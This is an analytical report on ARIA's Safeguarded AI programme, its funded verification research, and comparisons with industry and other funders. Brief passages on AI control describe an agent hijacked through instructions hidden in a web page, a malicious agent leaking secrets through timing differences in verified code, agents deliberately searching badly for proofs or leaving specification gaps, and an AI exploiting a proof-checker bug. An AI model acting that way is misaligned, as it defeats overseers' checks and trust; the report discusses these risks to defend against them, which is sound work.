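Each Blue Team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component while the Red Team watches. The Red Team then has a week to attack it, and in the last week the Blue Team studies the results and agrees a new target with ARIA. Ammann chose short cycles because nobody can predict how much AI will be able to verify a year from now. A team can pick a harder target when the models improve, and a bad choice wastes eight weeks rather than a whole project.

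Projects were due to begin on 1 September 2026 and must end by late November 2027, which is enough time for seven or eight cycles. Ammann expected a typical team to have two to four people and spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle. Over seven cycles that is up to £1.4 million, around half of a typical award. The seL4 developers spent most of their budget on experts' time, so the new projects will test how much of that time computing power can replace.

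The Red Team's main use is to look for what the proof leaves out, which gives testing a role in a programme that began with the objection that testing can't establish safety. In the waterworks example, attackers would waste their time trying to break the rule about approved devices, but they might find a way to add a device to the list. A week is short for this, even with six weeks to prepare, and in its call ARIA expected the Red Team to handle three to five Blue Teams at once.

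Ammann asked for targets that many other systems rely on. One of her examples was SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote server. A bug in the program that handles these logins can give an attacker full control of millions of machines. Another example was the proof checker itself. A bug in the checker would undermine every proof that relied on it, and an AI system rewarded for valid proofs may stumble on a bug that gets an invalid one accepted.

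Blue Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish their specifications and proofs, which avoids the first plan's problem with confidential specifications. If a team takes no steps to get its software into use within a year of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release it openly.

ARIA has since exceeded the original budget. Ammann's programme page lists eight projects worth £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. Two of ARIA's stated goals are to contain AI agents and to protect code on millions of Android devices. The page does not give the size of each award, name the Red Team, or make clear whether the £22 million includes the Red Team's contract. If the Red Team has to attack all eight projects in the same week, it will have much more work than ARIA planned for in the call.

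More Blue Teams can still apply. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a rolling competition with quarterly reviews, again offering £2.5–3.5 million per team. In November, ARIA had not confirmed the dates of the next round, and it warned applicants to Ammann's call that it would fund only a few more projects and might make no awards in some rounds. A team starting in January 2027 would have time for about five cycles.

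The Blue Teams don't have to use the programme's toolkit. In SoTA Letters, Ammann told applicants to take "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". That makes sense, because the toolkit was unfinished and the projects are short. But the security projects could then succeed with Lean or Dafny without showing that anyone needs the new language or database. In Ammann's thesis, success requires both good demonstrations and a toolkit "that makes those demonstrations possible", and the programme has yet to show that its toolkit does this.

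### Is this still AI alignment?

The biggest loss from the 2024 plan is the demonstration that a powerful AI system can safely run something physical. Ammann still hopes to reach power grids, transport and medical devices, and still describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup. But she had not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027. Even a call opened that January would have left teams less than a year before the programme ended.

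Dalrymple's limit on the probability of harm has also become less important. The new language should still be able to express such limits, but most of the security targets have yes-or-no rules, for example that no message from a stranger can make the program misuse its memory. These rules are easier to state and prove, and proving them will provide little evidence about whether it is feasible to guarantee a limit on the probability of harm.

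By the usual definition, the remaining work is cybersecurity rather than alignment, though a broader definition of alignment could include it. A verified firewall, for example, does not change any AI system's goals. It protects a waterworks from criminals in much the same way whether or not they use AI tools.

Some of the targets are closer to *AI control*, which means keeping people safe even if an AI system is working against them. One example in Ammann's call is a program that gives an AI agent a separate, unforgeable permission for each file, tool or internet address it may use. This limits what the agent can reach if an attacker takes it over, perhaps by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. The program doesn't try to make the agent itself trustworthy.

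In another example, everything an AI system produces would go through a series of safety checks before it could have any effect. The proof would show that no output can skip a check, but not that the checks are accurate. If they caught 99% of harmful outputs, about 100 out of 10,000 would still get through. Getting a system to produce fewer harmful outputs is a problem for alignment research.

Verification helps somewhat with alignment in the wider sense. If an AI system writes a program and a trusted checker accepts the proof, people get the behaviour they specified even if the AI had other aims. But the guarantee covers only what is in the specification. The rule for the waterworks' firewall restricts which commands it forwards but not how long it takes, so a malicious agent could write code that sends secrets to an outsider through tiny differences in timing.

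Ammann acknowledges that how much AI agents can help people still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are", and she lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, agents might deliberately search badly for proofs or leave gaps in the specifications they draft. The checker would catch invalid proofs, but people would have to find the gaps in the specifications.

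The interfaces for auditing are the part of the programme closest to alignment research, because alignment researchers also want to know how people can supervise work by faster and more capable systems. This is called *scalable oversight* in both alignment research and the thesis. Most of the programme's other work is better described as AI control or cybersecurity, though it could still make advanced AI less dangerous.

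## What has the funded research produced?

By early December 2026, researchers in the programme had proved theorems about combining safety proofs and built a prototype that solved more chip-verification problems than a leading commercial tool. ARIA had not announced a finished modelling language, a finished toolkit or a certified AI system in everyday use. It also had not reported a certified controller beating an uncertified one, which was Dalrymple's test for the machine-learning area.

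### Which results did ARIA pay for?

The reading list in the 2026 thesis is a poor guide to what the programme has produced. At least seven of the 17 works Ammann lists there appeared before the programme began in mid-2024, including the papers on seL4 and CompCert. At least two of the newer works had ARIA's support. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses small neural networks to verify chip designs. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) studies when proofs about the parts of a system can be combined into a proof about the whole.

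Researchers usually name their funders at the end of a paper, but rarely say how much each one paid. *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (2026) had support from a Safeguarded AI grant, the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the US Air Force. ARIA's share of the credit for such a paper is therefore unclear.

*Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (2026) had support from DARPA and ARIA, but the ARIA programme is not named in the acknowledgements. *Proof repair* means automatically updating old proofs after somebody changes a definition they rely on. If a program switches from storing dates as a day, month and year to storing them as a count of days, many proofs about dates will fail even though the theorems are still true. The subject would suit Safeguarded AI, because hundreds of AI agents working on one database would constantly run into this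 problem.

After proving most of their main results, the proof-repair researchers asked Claude whether any of those results explained why repair can remove old data types entirely. They had wondered about this but had not found a clear formal explanation. Claude connected the question to a proposition they had already proved.

### Verifying chips with neural networks

Engineers can't fix a bug in a chip's circuits after the chip is made. According to Giacobbe and colleagues, the median custom-chip project spends 60% of its time on verification. One method is *model checking*, in which software tries to prove that a design obeys a rule in every possible run. The software can take days on a small part of a chip, or never finish, so engineers often check only a limited number of steps.

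Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a buffer that holds up to seven packets of data. Its controller adds one packet per clock cycle until the buffer is full, then removes one per cycle until it is empty, and repeats. The engineers want to prove that the buffer will keep becoming full and becoming empty forever.

To show that the buffer keeps becoming full, the researchers give each state a score. The score is 14 in the first cycle after the buffer was full, then falls by one each cycle, reaching 8 when the buffer is empty and 1 when it is full again. It can return to 14 only after the buffer has been full. If the buffer stopped becoming full, the score would fall forever, which is impossible because it never goes below 1. A second score shows in the same way that the buffer keeps becoming empty.

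An engineer could work out these scores by hand, but most designs are harder. The researchers therefore trained neural networks to produce them:

1. They simulate the chip from random starting states and record each step.
2. They train a small neural network until its score falls on every recorded step where it should, and never rises where it shouldn't.
3. They convert the network to whole-number arithmetic, so that the proof covers exactly the calculation the checker sees.
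4. An automatic solver searches all possible steps, including those the simulation missed, for one that breaks the rule about the score.
5. If the solver finds such a step, the researchers add it to the training data and try again. If it proves that none exists, the design is correct.

As in the proof about the water tank, the solver only has to consider one step at a time, because if every step is right, a run of any length is right too.

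The team tested the new method on 194 problems, made by varying the size of ten standard designs. Each tool had up to five hours per problem. The new method solved 180, or 93%. The best commercial tool solved 156, and the leading academic tools, nuXmv and ABC, solved 117 and 57. A second commercial tool solved none.

The total hides a large difference between designs:

| Designs | Problems | Neural method | Best commercial tool | nuXmv | ABC |
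|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-Seg, Delay and Gray | 95 | 95 | 59 | 58 | 27 |
| VGA | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| The other six | 89 | 85 | 87 | 56 | 27 |

The neural method's lead over the commercial tool comes from three designs, which account for almost half the problems. On the other seven designs, the commercial tool led by 97 to 85. A different mix of problems could easily have reversed the ranking. Giacobbe and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalise, though they chose very common designs to reduce this risk.

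A chip company would do best to use both tools, which together solved at least 192 of the 194 problems because each did well where the other struggled. The neural method failed on every VGA problem because training got stuck before the network satisfied all the recorded steps. This is a common problem with neural networks, but it doesn't harm safety here because the method just fails to produce a proof.

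In the experiment, training usually took less than five minutes. It was faster than checking on 97% of the problems, and at least ten times faster on nearly half. These results also complicate a common argument for the programme, since Dalrymple and Ammann both expected certificates to be hard to find but easy to check. Checking a certificate may still be much easier than solving the whole problem from scratch, which is the comparison Giacobbe and colleagues make. But for large systems, the programme may need faster checkers more than cleverer ways to find certificates.

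This is the strongest experimental result with confirmed support from the programme. The researchers compared their prototype with serious competitors and released the code. The networks were also tiny, with two hidden layers of eight and five neurons, so a certificate can be much simpler than the system it describes.

However, the neural network in this work is the certificate, not the controller, so the experiment is not evidence that anyone can verify a large neural network running a power grid. A digital chip also has a finite number of states and a precise description, so the world model is about as reliable as a world model can be, except that a chip with a manufacturing defect may not match it. The rules in the experiment were yes-or-no rather than limits on a probability.

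### When do two safe systems make one safe system?

Capucci and Myers worked on a different problem, which is that two controllers can each be stable alone but unstable together. Suppose two voltage regulators have errors of x and y. Each reduces its own error at a rate equal to that error, but also reacts to twice its neighbour's error:

> x changes at the rate −x + 2y
>
> y changes at the rate −y + 2x

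If either error, x or y, stays at zero, the other shrinks to zero. But if both are 1, each grows at a rate of 1, and the regulators drive each other further from the correct voltage.

Capucci and Myers started from *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a method that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1985. For yes-or-no safety rules, engineers prove two things about each part:

If the part is in a safe state, its output meets the guarantee. If its input also meets the assumption, its next state is safe.

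They then check whether the guarantees of all the connected parts, together with an assumption about the outside world, imply that every part receives an acceptable input. If so, the whole system stays safe as long as it starts safe and the assumption holds.

This works even if the parts depend on each other in a loop. If every part is safe now, every output is acceptable now, so every input is acceptable and every part is still safe at the next step. The reasoning moves forward in time, so it isn't circular.

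Capucci and Myers's new idea is to treat a machine and its proof as a single object. They show that these objects connect by the same algebraic rules as the machines alone. Category theorists already had a detailed theory of how to connect machines, and the paper extends it to the proofs. It covers machines with fixed rules, machines that involve chance and systems of differential equations, although stability required a separate construction.

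Funded researchers have also proved a rule that lets a simplified model be checked in place of a detailed one. If a detailed model of 1,000 power lines always moves in step with a summary of ten regions, and the summary is safe, then the detailed model is safe too. This helps because a detailed model may have far too many states for a checker to consider one by one.

### Keeping some recovery in reserve

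Engineers often prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, a score that is zero when a system is in its intended state and positive otherwise. If the score keeps falling when nothing disturbs the system, the system returns to that state.

Suppose the second voltage regulator reacts to the first, but the first no longer reacts to the second. The outside world disturbs the first by an amount a:

> x changes at the rate −x + a
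>
> y changes at the rate −y + x

If the first regulator's score is x², it changes at a rate of 2x(−x + a), or −2x² + 2xa. Since 2xa is never more than x² + a², this rate is at most a² − x². By the same reasoning, the score y² changes at a rate of at most x² − y².

The obvious score for the whole system is x² + y². Adding the two limits gives a² − y². The x² terms cancel because the disturbance the first regulator passes on offsets all of its recovery, so this limit does not show that the first regulator recovers.

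The solution is to count the first regulator's score twice. The total 2x² + y² changes at a rate of at most

> 2(a² − x²) + (x² − y²) = 2a² − x² − y².

Once the outside disturbance stops, this total keeps falling until both errors reach zero. Capucci and Myers track how much of each system's recovery a connection uses up. If the connections leave enough of that recovery unused, the combined system is stable. No weights can work for the two regulators that react to each other, because their combined system is unstable.

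Control engineers already knew that stable systems remain stable when connected in a line like this. Capucci and Myers use that result as their worked example to show that the general theory recovers it. The paper is valuable because it provides one set of rules for many kinds of system, which a shared modelling language needs.

The paper is theoretical and leaves practical software for later. Nobody has yet shown that these rules save time on a real power grid, or that an engineer with no training in category theory can use them. The rules for stability also do not establish a limit on the probability of harm. Capucci and Myers want to extend their method to supermartingales, the danger scores that can be used to prove such a limit.

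### Proofs about chance

Mirco Giacobbe and Alessandro Abate, who both lead theory projects, had been working on those scores before ARIA chose its grantees. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced certificates for a much wider class of rules than "never overload". The paper appeared in May 2024, the month applications for the theory grants closed, so it is better seen as a reason to fund the researchers than as a product of the programme.

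Their certificates can handle rules about what must keep happening. Suppose a grid operator wants to know that no fault lasts for ever. When there is a fault, engineers repair it in any given minute with probability 0.1. Let the score be 10 during a fault and 0 at other times. After one minute of a fault, the average score is

> 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9,

so it falls by one. The score may jump back up when a new fault occurs, but only after the grid has been working normally. If a fault lasted for ever, the score would have to keep falling on average without ever going below zero. The probability of a permanent fault is therefore zero.

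The 2024 method gives guarantees of this kind, which hold with probability 1 but can still be too weak to be useful. In this example, a fault lasts more than an hour about 0.18% of the time, which would be too often for a hospital with an hour of battery power. Dalrymple's specifications need a numerical limit on the probability, such as less than 1 in 10,000.

Researchers inside and outside the programme have since filled that gap. In May 2025, *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, by Thomas Henzinger and colleagues, extended the approach to rules that need to hold only with a stated probability. None of its four authors leads an ARIA theory project. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy had published *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* a month earlier.

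Other work addresses the risk that the world model is wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a running system for signs that its certificate no longer holds. Users can limit the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm. The monitor detected violations in a range of simulated control tasks. ARIA isn't known to have funded this research.

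A simple monitor could achieve such a limit by making imaginary bets. In the substation example, the certificate assumed that the load rises with probability 0.2 each minute, and the true probability might be 0.3. The monitor starts with £1. It multiplies its money by 1.5 whenever the load rises and by 0.875 whenever it falls. If the certificate's figure is right, the average multiplier is

> 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1,

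so the monitor gains nothing on average. The chance that it ever reaches £100 is then at most 1%, and it can raise the alarm at that point.

If the true probability is 0.3, the money tends to grow, but it takes nearly three hours on average to reach £100. A load that is going to overload the substation does so in less than 20 minutes on average. Such a monitor would be good at detecting a wrong model over weeks of ordinary operation, but could easily be too late to prevent the first accident.

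None of these results certifies an AI agent that writes software or uses the internet. ARIA still lists Abate's project on certifying agents as active, so it may yet produce such a result.

### What did the pilot projects deliver?

ARIA wanted the applications area to prove that quantitative guarantees could let people benefit from AI in safety-critical work. According to a summary of the call by Funds for Companies, it also hoped to answer sceptics who thought such guarantees would not make AI more valuable to the economy. Both aims depended more on evidence that somebody would pay for the result than on new mathematics.

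ARIA chose nine teams, two of them at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The energy project, SAGEflex, studied how AI could coordinate the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Great Britain expects to connect to its grid. Small changes in when these devices use power could free up as much energy as several large power stations produce.

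A central computer would struggle to control so many devices. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, each device learns by trial and error to make its own decisions while cooperating with the others. Individually harmless decisions can still cause harm when combined. If a million 7-kilowatt car chargers all switch on in response to the same price drop, demand jumps by 7 gigawatts.

Thomas Morstyn, who leads the project, said that power companies had not adopted the technique because it lacked safety guarantees. If he is right, the project is close to an ideal test of Dalrymple's economic argument, since a certificate would open a market that ordinary AI can't enter. His team planned to write safety specifications, test problems and software for comparing different AI controllers. That software could have been used for the comparison with an uncertified baseline, but neither Oxford nor ARIA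 has announced such a comparison.

The other Oxford team, under Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, worked on AI that analyses and automates business processes, such as order handling. They planned to use PRISM, an established tool for calculating the probabilities of different outcomes in a system. Yoshida also led one of the theory projects, so at least one researcher had a direct reason to apply ideas from the theory work.

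The supply-chain team, SAILS, has produced more. Its members interviewed over 80 people in the drug industry, built a library of supply-chain models, and used what they learned to choose the most promising uses for certified AI. According to Ammann's programme page, they are now working with companies to build and test products.

The interviews are good evidence about what the industry wants, and the models may be useful to others. But ARIA has not said how accurate the models are, whether anyone has proved a safety property with them, or how much money or time the products might save. It has published even less about the projects on biological medicines and ageing infrastructure. ARIA also suggested telecommunications and clinical trials as applications, but has not reported a finished system in either field.

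Most of the pilots should have ended by now unless ARIA extended them. None produced a certified controller, but ARIA hadn't asked them to, because they were only preparation for the now-cancelled second phase. ARIA has no funding call under way for turning the models into products, so the teams must rely on extensions, companies or other funders.

The work of the six sociotechnical teams is the hardest to assess. ARIA has announced no finished method that a regulator or company could use to choose a safety limit. In May 2026, Ammann still described combining people's preferences as an open challenge, especially when their attitudes to risk are only partly known.

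She also pointed out that a proof's value depends on how many organisations are willing to act on it. A regulator, for example, needs to know that the software a company has installed is the software the proof covers. Existing cryptographic methods can help, but she thought they needed more work before they could do this at the necessary scale. These problems are at least as important to the programme as the mathematics, and a good solution might be a law or an institution rather than a paper.

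### How close is the programme to its own goals?

The programme has set itself many goals since 2024, and five are concrete enough to compare with the public record:

| Goal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A single definition of the modelling languages | Not published |
| Theory teams that build on each other's results | Some clear examples, but the full extent is not public |
| A working toolkit | Parts exist, and ARIA is still building and testing the whole |
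| A certified controller that beats an uncertified one in simulation | No result announced |
| A certified system in an organisation's everyday operations | No deployment announced |

The most important gap for the theory teams is the missing definition of the language. It was due in September 2026 under the 2025 timetable, but ARIA still calls it an "intended output". ARIA may have changed the deadline when it rewrote the programme, but the teams building the software can't wait indefinitely for the definition.

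Ammann wants the definition to include the exact meaning of the languages, operations for joining models, a storage format that tracks changes, and a library of theorems about when proofs combine. Capucci and Myers have contributed to the operations and the library. Their paper is a good sign that the library is possible, but a collection of papers in different notations would not serve as a common definition.

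Fifteen of the 22 theory projects are active and the other seven have closed, according to Ammann's list of funded projects. The closed ones include Ohad Kammar's project at Edinburgh on the "core representation underlying safeguarded AI", which sounds closer to the shared language than any other project. It may have closed because its work was finished, so the closure doesn't show that ARIA gave up on the shared language.

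The evidence on cooperation is more encouraging. Capucci and Myers lead separate projects but wrote their paper together. They thanked Giacobbe and David Corfield, who lead two other projects, and cited Abate and Giacobbe's certificates as the basis for their next step. The paper on symmetric programming also benefited from comments by Nicola Gambino and Sam Staton, who lead two other theory projects.

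A team using another team's theorem in its software is stronger evidence that the teams are working as one programme than comments and citations are. Giacobbe and colleagues had to build their chip verifier from existing tools because the programme's own tools did not exist in 2024. The surveys ARIA planned to send its grantees would be much better evidence, but they are confidential, so outsiders can't use them.

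The most visible part of the toolkit is CatColab, the Topos Institute's modelling tool. The programme can use it to try out ideas about modelling, but Ammann's full design also needs a database that rejects unproved changes, fast proof checking and support for learned certificates. ARIA has not announced a demonstration in which users combine these parts to take a problem from a first model to a checked proof.

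ARIA has not reported results from a convincing test of the interfaces, which would involve planting mistakes in specifications and measuring how many a small team of reviewers caught and how long they took. The software is not late under the 2025 timetable, which gave the platform teams until August or September 2027.

The programme has not produced the controller, and ARIA cancelled the organisation that was supposed to train it. Researchers elsewhere in the programme could still produce one, and general-purpose AI might make this easier, but nobody is now assigned to do so. Because the programme has not tried the full experiment, the lack of a controller is weak evidence about whether Dalrymple's idea would have worked.

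The eight cybersecurity projects could give ARIA its first real deployment. If they began on 1 September as planned, each team has finished one eight-week cycle and will finish another shortly before Christmas. ARIA has not published the results of the Red Team's first attacks. Ammann wants users to be able to compare the finished software with what they already use, so it will need to be fast and easy to install as well as secure.

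Success there would meet her goals but not all of ARIA's earlier ones. In describing the original applications work, ARIA wrote that the programme's success would depend on showing that "our gatekeeper AI actually works in a safety-critical domain". A verified login program on millions of servers could prevent a great deal of damage, and would probably be the programme's most valuable result so far. But it would not show whether a gatekeeper can make a powerful AI system safe enough to run a power grid.

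## Would the work have happened without ARIA, and would an open competition have chosen better?

ARIA should only start a programme if the work is unlikely to happen without it. Dalrymple's plan as a whole seemed to meet this test in early 2024, because so few researchers were trying to prove numerical limits on the harm an AI system might do. The software projects the programme took on in 2026 are less likely to meet it, because by then AI companies were verifying software on a large scale with their own money.

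### 123 libraries in a few weeks

The best example comes from Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published on 22 October 2026, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse.

The team started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large amounts of varied data to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had such tests for all 123 libraries. Fuzzing finds many bugs but tries only a tiny share of the possible inputs. An input of just eight bytes can take about 18 billion billion values, and a computer that tried a million a second would need nearly 600,000 years to test them all.

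According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a claim that the compiled program would exit normally for any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the trusted core of Rocq, a long-established proof assistant, checked them. The team proved 239 of these claims in a few weeks.

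The proofs were too long for anyone to read. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, put them at about 180 million lines in total. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) put the total at a billion lines.

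Claude also fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. It proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. This is a stronger result because it covers what the program does as well as whether it crashes.

In another experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of Python. The proof didn't show that the description itself was right, so the researchers had to test it by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases.

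The main proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on a modelled version of Linux and a RISC-V processor, and only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests use. Even a library that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy the rule against crashing.

Other companies are already working on some of these gaps. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. Eight days after Anthropic's post, two security firms, Zellic and V12, published a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library it relies on. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes it as probably the first of its kind. Like Anthropic and Theorem, the firms worked on the compiled program, so a bug in the compiler can't undermine the proof. Ammann had also asked for proofs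 at this level.

These projects support the idea that AI can write proofs without being trusted to check them. They also show that such work could be done without ARIA's toolkit. Anthropic and Theorem used Rocq and, for the Python interpreter, Verus, which both existed before the programme began.

### Other money for proofs

VentureBeat reported that Theorem had four employees when it raised $6 million. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that Axiom, a start-up that wants to verify every line of code that AI writes, had raised $200 million. That is about two and a half times the budget of Safeguarded AI.

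*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the new interest in formal verification to AI coding. Programmers no longer fully understand the code they ship, AI makes proofs easier to produce, and once writing software is fast, the remaining gains come from knowing that it works. All of this would have happened without ARIA.

Charities and other public bodies also fund similar work. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, a centre at the think tank RAND conceived and funds a project in which Galois, a software company, works with Math, Inc. to verify old C code in critical infrastructure. The project aims to cut the work from person-years to person-days. Cryspen's *EIC Transition Project* describes European Innovation Council work on verifying AI-generated code. Renaissance Philanthropy announced that Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave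 $10 million for the proof assistant Lean and its mathematical library.

General-purpose AI also became good at proofs without ARIA's £18 million. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that Claude, working largely on its own, had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dalrymple's prediction that the abilities would arrive "by default" was therefore right for this part of the machine-learning work. The proof is much weaker evidence on whether Claude could write a sound model of a power grid.

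### What would be missing without ARIA?

The answer varies a lot across the programme:

| Part of the programme | Who else is working on it | What ARIA probably adds |
|---|---|---|
| Verified security software | Anthropic and Theorem, Zellic and V12, Galois, Cryspen | Some, mostly through its choice of targets and its Red Team |
| Tests of how well AI verifies software | Beneficial AI Foundation | Some |
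| Interfaces for large proof projects | Beneficial AI Foundation | Some |
| A public database that rejects unproved changes | No close equivalent is known | A lot, if it works |
| One language for software and uncertain physical systems | Academics, mostly on separate pieces | A lot, if it works |
| Public methods for choosing safety limits | Academics in economics and law | Probably a lot |

These judgements are based on public information, and companies may have private tools that fill some of the gaps. A company whose AI agents write millions of lines of proof has good reason to build a better database for them, but less reason to share it with competitors.

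ARIA's work on tests and interfaces overlaps most clearly with work by others. ARIA pays for Metron, a Galois project to measure how well AI can verify software. Metron will keep a set of problems secret so that AI models can't learn the answers in training, and will release its tools so that AI companies can train with them. The Beneficial AI Foundation, a non-profit, already has a benchmark with 7,141 problems in Lean and 2,334 in Verus (Lummis, 2026, *GSAI Seminar March 2026*). Tegmark has presented the foundation's open toolkit, VeriLib, and a map of a cryptography library showing how its functions depend on one another and which have been verified. An interface team at ARIA would want to build something similar.

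Most of the database's components exist as well. Ammann writes that version control, distributed databases and proof assistants have each "matured substantially in isolation", and that the programme is betting on combining them for AI agents. Combining them is a reasonable job for a public funder, because the result would be widely useful but hard to sell. However, Ammann lists the database's maintenance after 2027 as an open question.

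The case that the work needed ARIA is strongest for the common language. A start-up can sell verified software now, but few customers want a mathematical framework that combines computer programs, physical processes and uncertainty not expressed as probabilities. Some of the research, such as Abate and Giacobbe's work on certificates, would still have gone ahead. Without the programme, researchers would probably have written papers on many of the pieces without anyone being paid to combine them.

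By this measure, ARIA moved its money the wrong way when it cancelled the second applications phase and turned to cybersecurity. Few others were paying for guarantees in the field it left, and companies were about to spend far more on cybersecurity than ARIA could.

The cybersecurity projects can still be useful, because ARIA can pay for work on widely used software whose maintainers can't afford it, and outsiders will be able to see the specifications and proofs. Anthropic invited outsiders to check its work but published only a selection of it, including the proofs for programs that had needed no changes.

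ARIA's work on specifications also becomes more valuable as proofs get easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer used a couple of short prompts to have Claude formalise some of the company's code, which led to 16 fixes. They welcome this as a way to find bugs but don't think it shows that the code is correct. They write that the difficulty is now in choosing the model, the assumptions and the specification. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but ARIA's teams reached the same conclusion.

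### Two open competitions

The UK also had an alternative to ARIA's method. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. AISI set two broad questions and let researchers propose their own answers: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed applications from everyone, including people new to the field.

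AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether anyone could act on the results. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals, and AISI funded 60.

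The fund grew from £15 million at its launch to £27 million by February 2026. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reported that £5.6 million of this came from OpenAI. Dalrymple had wanted the AI industry to pay for more safety research, and this fund brought in industry money for it. ARIA is also one of the fund's 16 backers, so the agency has supported both ways of choosing research.

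Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Three of the winners show how different the projects are:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is building an AI system that keeps track of how trustworthy its information is. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives to study how to control AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget.
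- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

The AI for Math Fund is closer to ARIA's tooling work. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* describes the charity's open calls for new ideas for applying AI to mathematics. XTX Markets was the fund's first donor. The University of Cambridge puts the fund's 2025 awards at $18 million (£13.2 million), which went to 29 projects. Donors later added $13 million, and a new round opened in 2026.

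| | Safeguarded AI | Alignment Project | AI for Math Fund, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £59m | Over £27m | £13.2m |
| Projects | At least 45 | Over 60 | 29 |
| Average award | About £159,000 for theory and £2.75m for cybersecurity | About £450,000 | About £455,000 |
| Who proposed the research questions | The programme director | Applicants, within AISI's two questions | Applicants, within AI for mathematics |

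It is too early to compare results. AISI announced its grants in February 2026, more than a year and a half after Safeguarded AI began, and has not reported any findings from them. A donor to the AI for Math Fund has said that it is "already catalyzing frontier research", but donors tend to judge their own gifts favourably.

Most of Dalrymple's theory projects were small enough for either fund, and the AI for Math Fund did pay for similar work. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* describes one of the fund's grants, for a new kind of proof assistant that combines the flexibility of language models with strict logic. But the Alignment Project's upper limit of £1 million would have ruled out the platform, the machine-learning organisation and each of the cybersecurity teams at the size ARIA planned.

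### What one plan can do

A modelling language is of little use if the database can't store it and the interfaces can't display it. ARIA can require its platform teams to use the theorists' definitions, but the Sheffield team doesn't have to make its proof assistant work with the other 28 projects in its fund. Capucci and Myers's joint paper is an example of the cooperation a shared plan should encourage.

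The programme has not yet shown that this advantage is worth much. The language is still undefined, and Giacobbe and colleagues built their successful chip verifier from existing tools. Anthropic and Theorem also made many parts fit together, because they needed them for one job. A company with a specific task may be better at making parts fit together than a funder designing for every possible user.

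Dalrymple could also back ideas that many reviewers would have turned down. A committee that averages scores tends to favour proposals nobody dislikes, and in 2024 a plan to make AI safe with category theory could easily have divided reviewers. By 2025, though, the subject was less neglected. One of the Alignment Project's advisers praised the fund's search for "provable guarantees of alignment" in a statement published by AISI. The Stanford project also suggests that an open competition can support unusual ideas.

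ARIA was faster than AISI's Alignment Project. ARIA's cybersecurity projects were due to start three and a half months after the call opened, while the Alignment Project took nearly seven months from opening its call to announcing its grants. This was partly because AISI had far more proposals to read, from people in many fields. AISI's *How to apply* allowed only a week between the deadline and the first-stage results. If AISI kept to that timetable, it assessed more than 100 applications a day, which can't have left much time to consider an unfamiliar idea.

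The largest difference in speed came after the awards. Dalrymple and three colleagues stopped an £18 million competition after a couple of conversations. A responsive funder can also close a scheme quickly, but would struggle to redirect 60 independent teams towards a new goal.

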